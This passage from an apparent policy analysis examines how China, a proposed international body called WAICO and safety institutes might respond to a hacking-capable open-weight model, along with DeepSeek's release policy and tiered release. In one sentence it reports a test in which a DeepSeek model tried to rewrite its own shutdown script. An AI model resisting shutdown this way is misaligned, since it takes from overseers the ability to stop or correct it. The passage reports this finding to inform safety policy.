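The rest of China's system relies on persuasion. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its 2025 version covers the misuse of open-source models and loss of control, but companies are not legally required to follow it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in early 2025 by universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes, is China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its members can test models, but the association has no known power to demand access to a model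 or delay a release.

DeepSeek's policy is stricter than anything the government has published. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company released a summary of the policy on 3 December 2026 and now approves the release of weights separately from its online service. It compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

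DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open one, but a stronger model needs more analysis, safeguards and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company tests these models without its online safeguards because people who download them won't have those safeguards.

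The policy also refers to red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the safety organization Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under these rules, DeepSeek should hold back the hypothetical model. But DeepSeek can change its policy or judge its own evidence generously, and the policy does not bind other companies.

### From the first warning to the clean-up

| Step | Chinese authorities | WAICO | Safety-institute network |
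|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of the danger | From the company or Chinese testers | Only if a member passes it on | From tests of the paid service |
| Right to a warning | None known for this situation | None | None |
| Asking for a delay | Yes, with authority over the company | Yes, but slowly | Yes, as outsiders |
| Stopping publication | Yes | No | No |
| Helping afterwards | Emergency teams and security companies | Could arrange help for members | Could test the model and advise defenders |

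The company would learn of the danger first, and for a while nobody else might know. WAICO has no testers. Foreign testers could try the model through the paid service during the twelve days, but the company's filters would be on. In a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reported. A tester in London or Singapore might therefore see a much milder model than the one about to be released.

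No known Chinese rule requires a developer to report a dangerous ability that it discovers before release. The vulnerability rules could make it harder to warn people. If the tests revealed an unknown flaw in hospital software, the company could tell the software's maker, even a foreign one, but it could not give the unpublished details to other foreign organizations, including the British institute and Senegal's health ministry. Before WAICO could run any incident reporting system, it would need to find out whether its Shanghai secretariat counts as foreign. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might carry a warning, but only if both governments agreed that an unreleased model can count as an incident.

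Anyone may ask the company to wait, but WAICO would struggle to make that request within twelve days. Its Council normally meets only once a year, and unless its rules of procedure allow urgent sessions, the weights would probably be released before officials had agreed on a meeting date. Individual governments could act faster. For example, Kazakhstan's AI minister could call Beijing the same afternoon, with or without WAICO.

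A joint request from WAICO members could still carry more weight than a Western one. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration has reportedly considered trade restrictions on Moonshot, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Chinese officials could easily take an American request for delay as an attempt to protect American companies. Brazil and Indonesia have no comparable companies to protect, and they are among the countries China says it founded WAICO to serve. If a dozen such governments asked for three months to protect their hospitals, China would find it embarrassing to refuse.

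Only the company or the Chinese government could stop publication. An American website could refuse to host the files, but the company could post them elsewhere. Webster expects officials to intervene only when security risks that cannot be mitigated outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of openness. He thinks this may happen later than some people hope. Chinese networks are already vulnerable to foreign hackers, so a new tool may not change officials' view of the danger much. Officials may also expect American companies, which are ahead, to run into new dangers first.

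These calculations are mostly about China's own safety. A model that mainly endangered clinics in Mozambique would matter less to Chinese officials, except for the damage to China's reputation. Webster cites the recriminations over Covid as an example of such damage. Officials show signs of becoming more cautious. Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

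If the weights came out anyway, national computer emergency teams, which already exchange warnings across borders, would handle most of the response. Attackers could exploit published fixes, as Epoch AI did with Firefox, so the teams' most urgent job would be to get security updates installed first. The safety institutes could measure what the model can do and tell defenders what to expect. WAICO would be most useful at this stage, after the release, when its matching platform could find engineers for a hospital that has none.

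### The case for publishing

China presents open models as help for developing countries, and under its agreement, WAICO is to encourage joint open-source work. Cheung and Wang describe access to models as WAICO's main offering, as loans were for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. If WAICO asked China to delay a model's release, it would be asking China to hold back the organization's main attraction.

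There is a serious argument for publishing even a model that is good at hacking. Publication gives users control over their data and software and lets independent researchers study the weights. UK AISI says some of its own safety research requires such access. Publication also keeps a few companies from deciding who may use the best systems.

The argument applies to security work too. Axios reported that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 this year to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, after American models refused to help. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

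These arguments are convincing for most models that Chinese companies have published, but weaker for the hypothetical one. Outside scrutiny is most valuable for finding unknown dangers, and the company already knows about this one. Defenders would gain from the model, but a hospital would have to protect all its computers, because an attacker needs only one that is unprotected. Hospitals with few engineers would take the longest to do this, and many of them are in countries that signed the WAICO agreement.

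The hardest argument to answer is that holding back models would concentrate power. Hacking ability tends to improve along with programming ability, so companies that held back every model good at hacking might soon hold back every good model. Most governments would then depend on a few American and Chinese suppliers. A company can defend delaying a release much more easily if it says what would end the delay.

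Countries that rely on open models also can't assume that China will keep providing them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that the Chinese government would continue to support open models. In 2026, Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, probably for business reasons, according to Webster, but it later returned to publishing weights. Clear conditions for release would make it easier for WAICO's members to plan.

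### Tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports tiered release, in which developers open a model in stages and widen access as they show that it is safe. Cheung and Wang describe similar proposals from Chinese scholars. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested a simple filing for basic open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release for technology central to national security. Huang Li would ban publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the part about vulnerabilities would already have prevented the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

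The company could keep the weights private and continue selling filtered access. Foreign customers could still use the model, because the October export proposals do not cover access through a company's online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Security teams could use a less restricted version on the company's computers to find flaws and help repair them. The company could publish the weights once software makers had issued fixes and new tests showed that the model no longer gave attackers much extra help.

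Someone would have to decide which security teams to trust with the model. Z.ai chose its own partners for GLM-5.3. WAICO could let each member nominate its national emergency team, which would give Lesotho's team the same claim to access as a large Chinese company. But Western governments accuse state agencies in China, Russia and Iran of hacking foreign infrastructure, and all three countries have signed the agreement. Giving every member an unrestricted hacking tool would defeat the purpose of limiting access to trusted teams. It would be safer for the model's developer to scan the software that members rely on and send the results to the software's makers. Z.ai already offers scans to open-source maintainers.

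Another weakness of DeepSeek's version of tiered release is that its lowest tier depends on what competitors have published. If another company released the dangerous model, that model would become the new reference for hacking, and DeepSeek could then publish anything weaker without further analysis. This makes sense for a single release, since a second model with the same abilities adds little danger, but across the industry it lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone. China's government could prevent this with a fixed limit for all Chinese developers. WAICO could recommend a limit, but a company in a hurry could ignore it.

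### If the model were American and closed

If a company in California had instead built the model and kept the weights private, the immediate danger would be smaller. The company would still control the model, and attackers would have to steal the weights or get around the service's safeguards.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's Mythos, which found old flaws in widely used software. According to Webster, Anthropic limited access to organizations it trusted so that they could strengthen their defences, and later released a less capable version to the public.

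WAICO's members would be safer than in the Chinese case, but they would have even less influence. They would benefit when software makers issued fixes, because their hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. But a bank in Tashkent would get early access only if the company chose it, and the American government might object. It tried to control who could use Mythos even after Anthropic had restricted access.

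No member government could give the company orders, and WAICO would have no right to see test results. China could raise the matter in its talks with the United States, but it would have no duty to tell WAICO's other members what it learned. Kenya might find out more through the safety-institute network than through WAICO. In the Chinese case, WAICO's members could at least appeal to a government that wants their support. The American government has shown no such interest in WAICO.

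WAICO could still help its members prepare. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about two to seven months, depending on the measure, so governments can roughly estimate from an announcement like the one about Mythos when attackers might have a similar tool without safeguards. WAICO could circulate a list of the systems most at risk and help members find engineers. Ministries in Senegal or Laos could then use those months to update hospital computers and replace software that its makers no longer patch.
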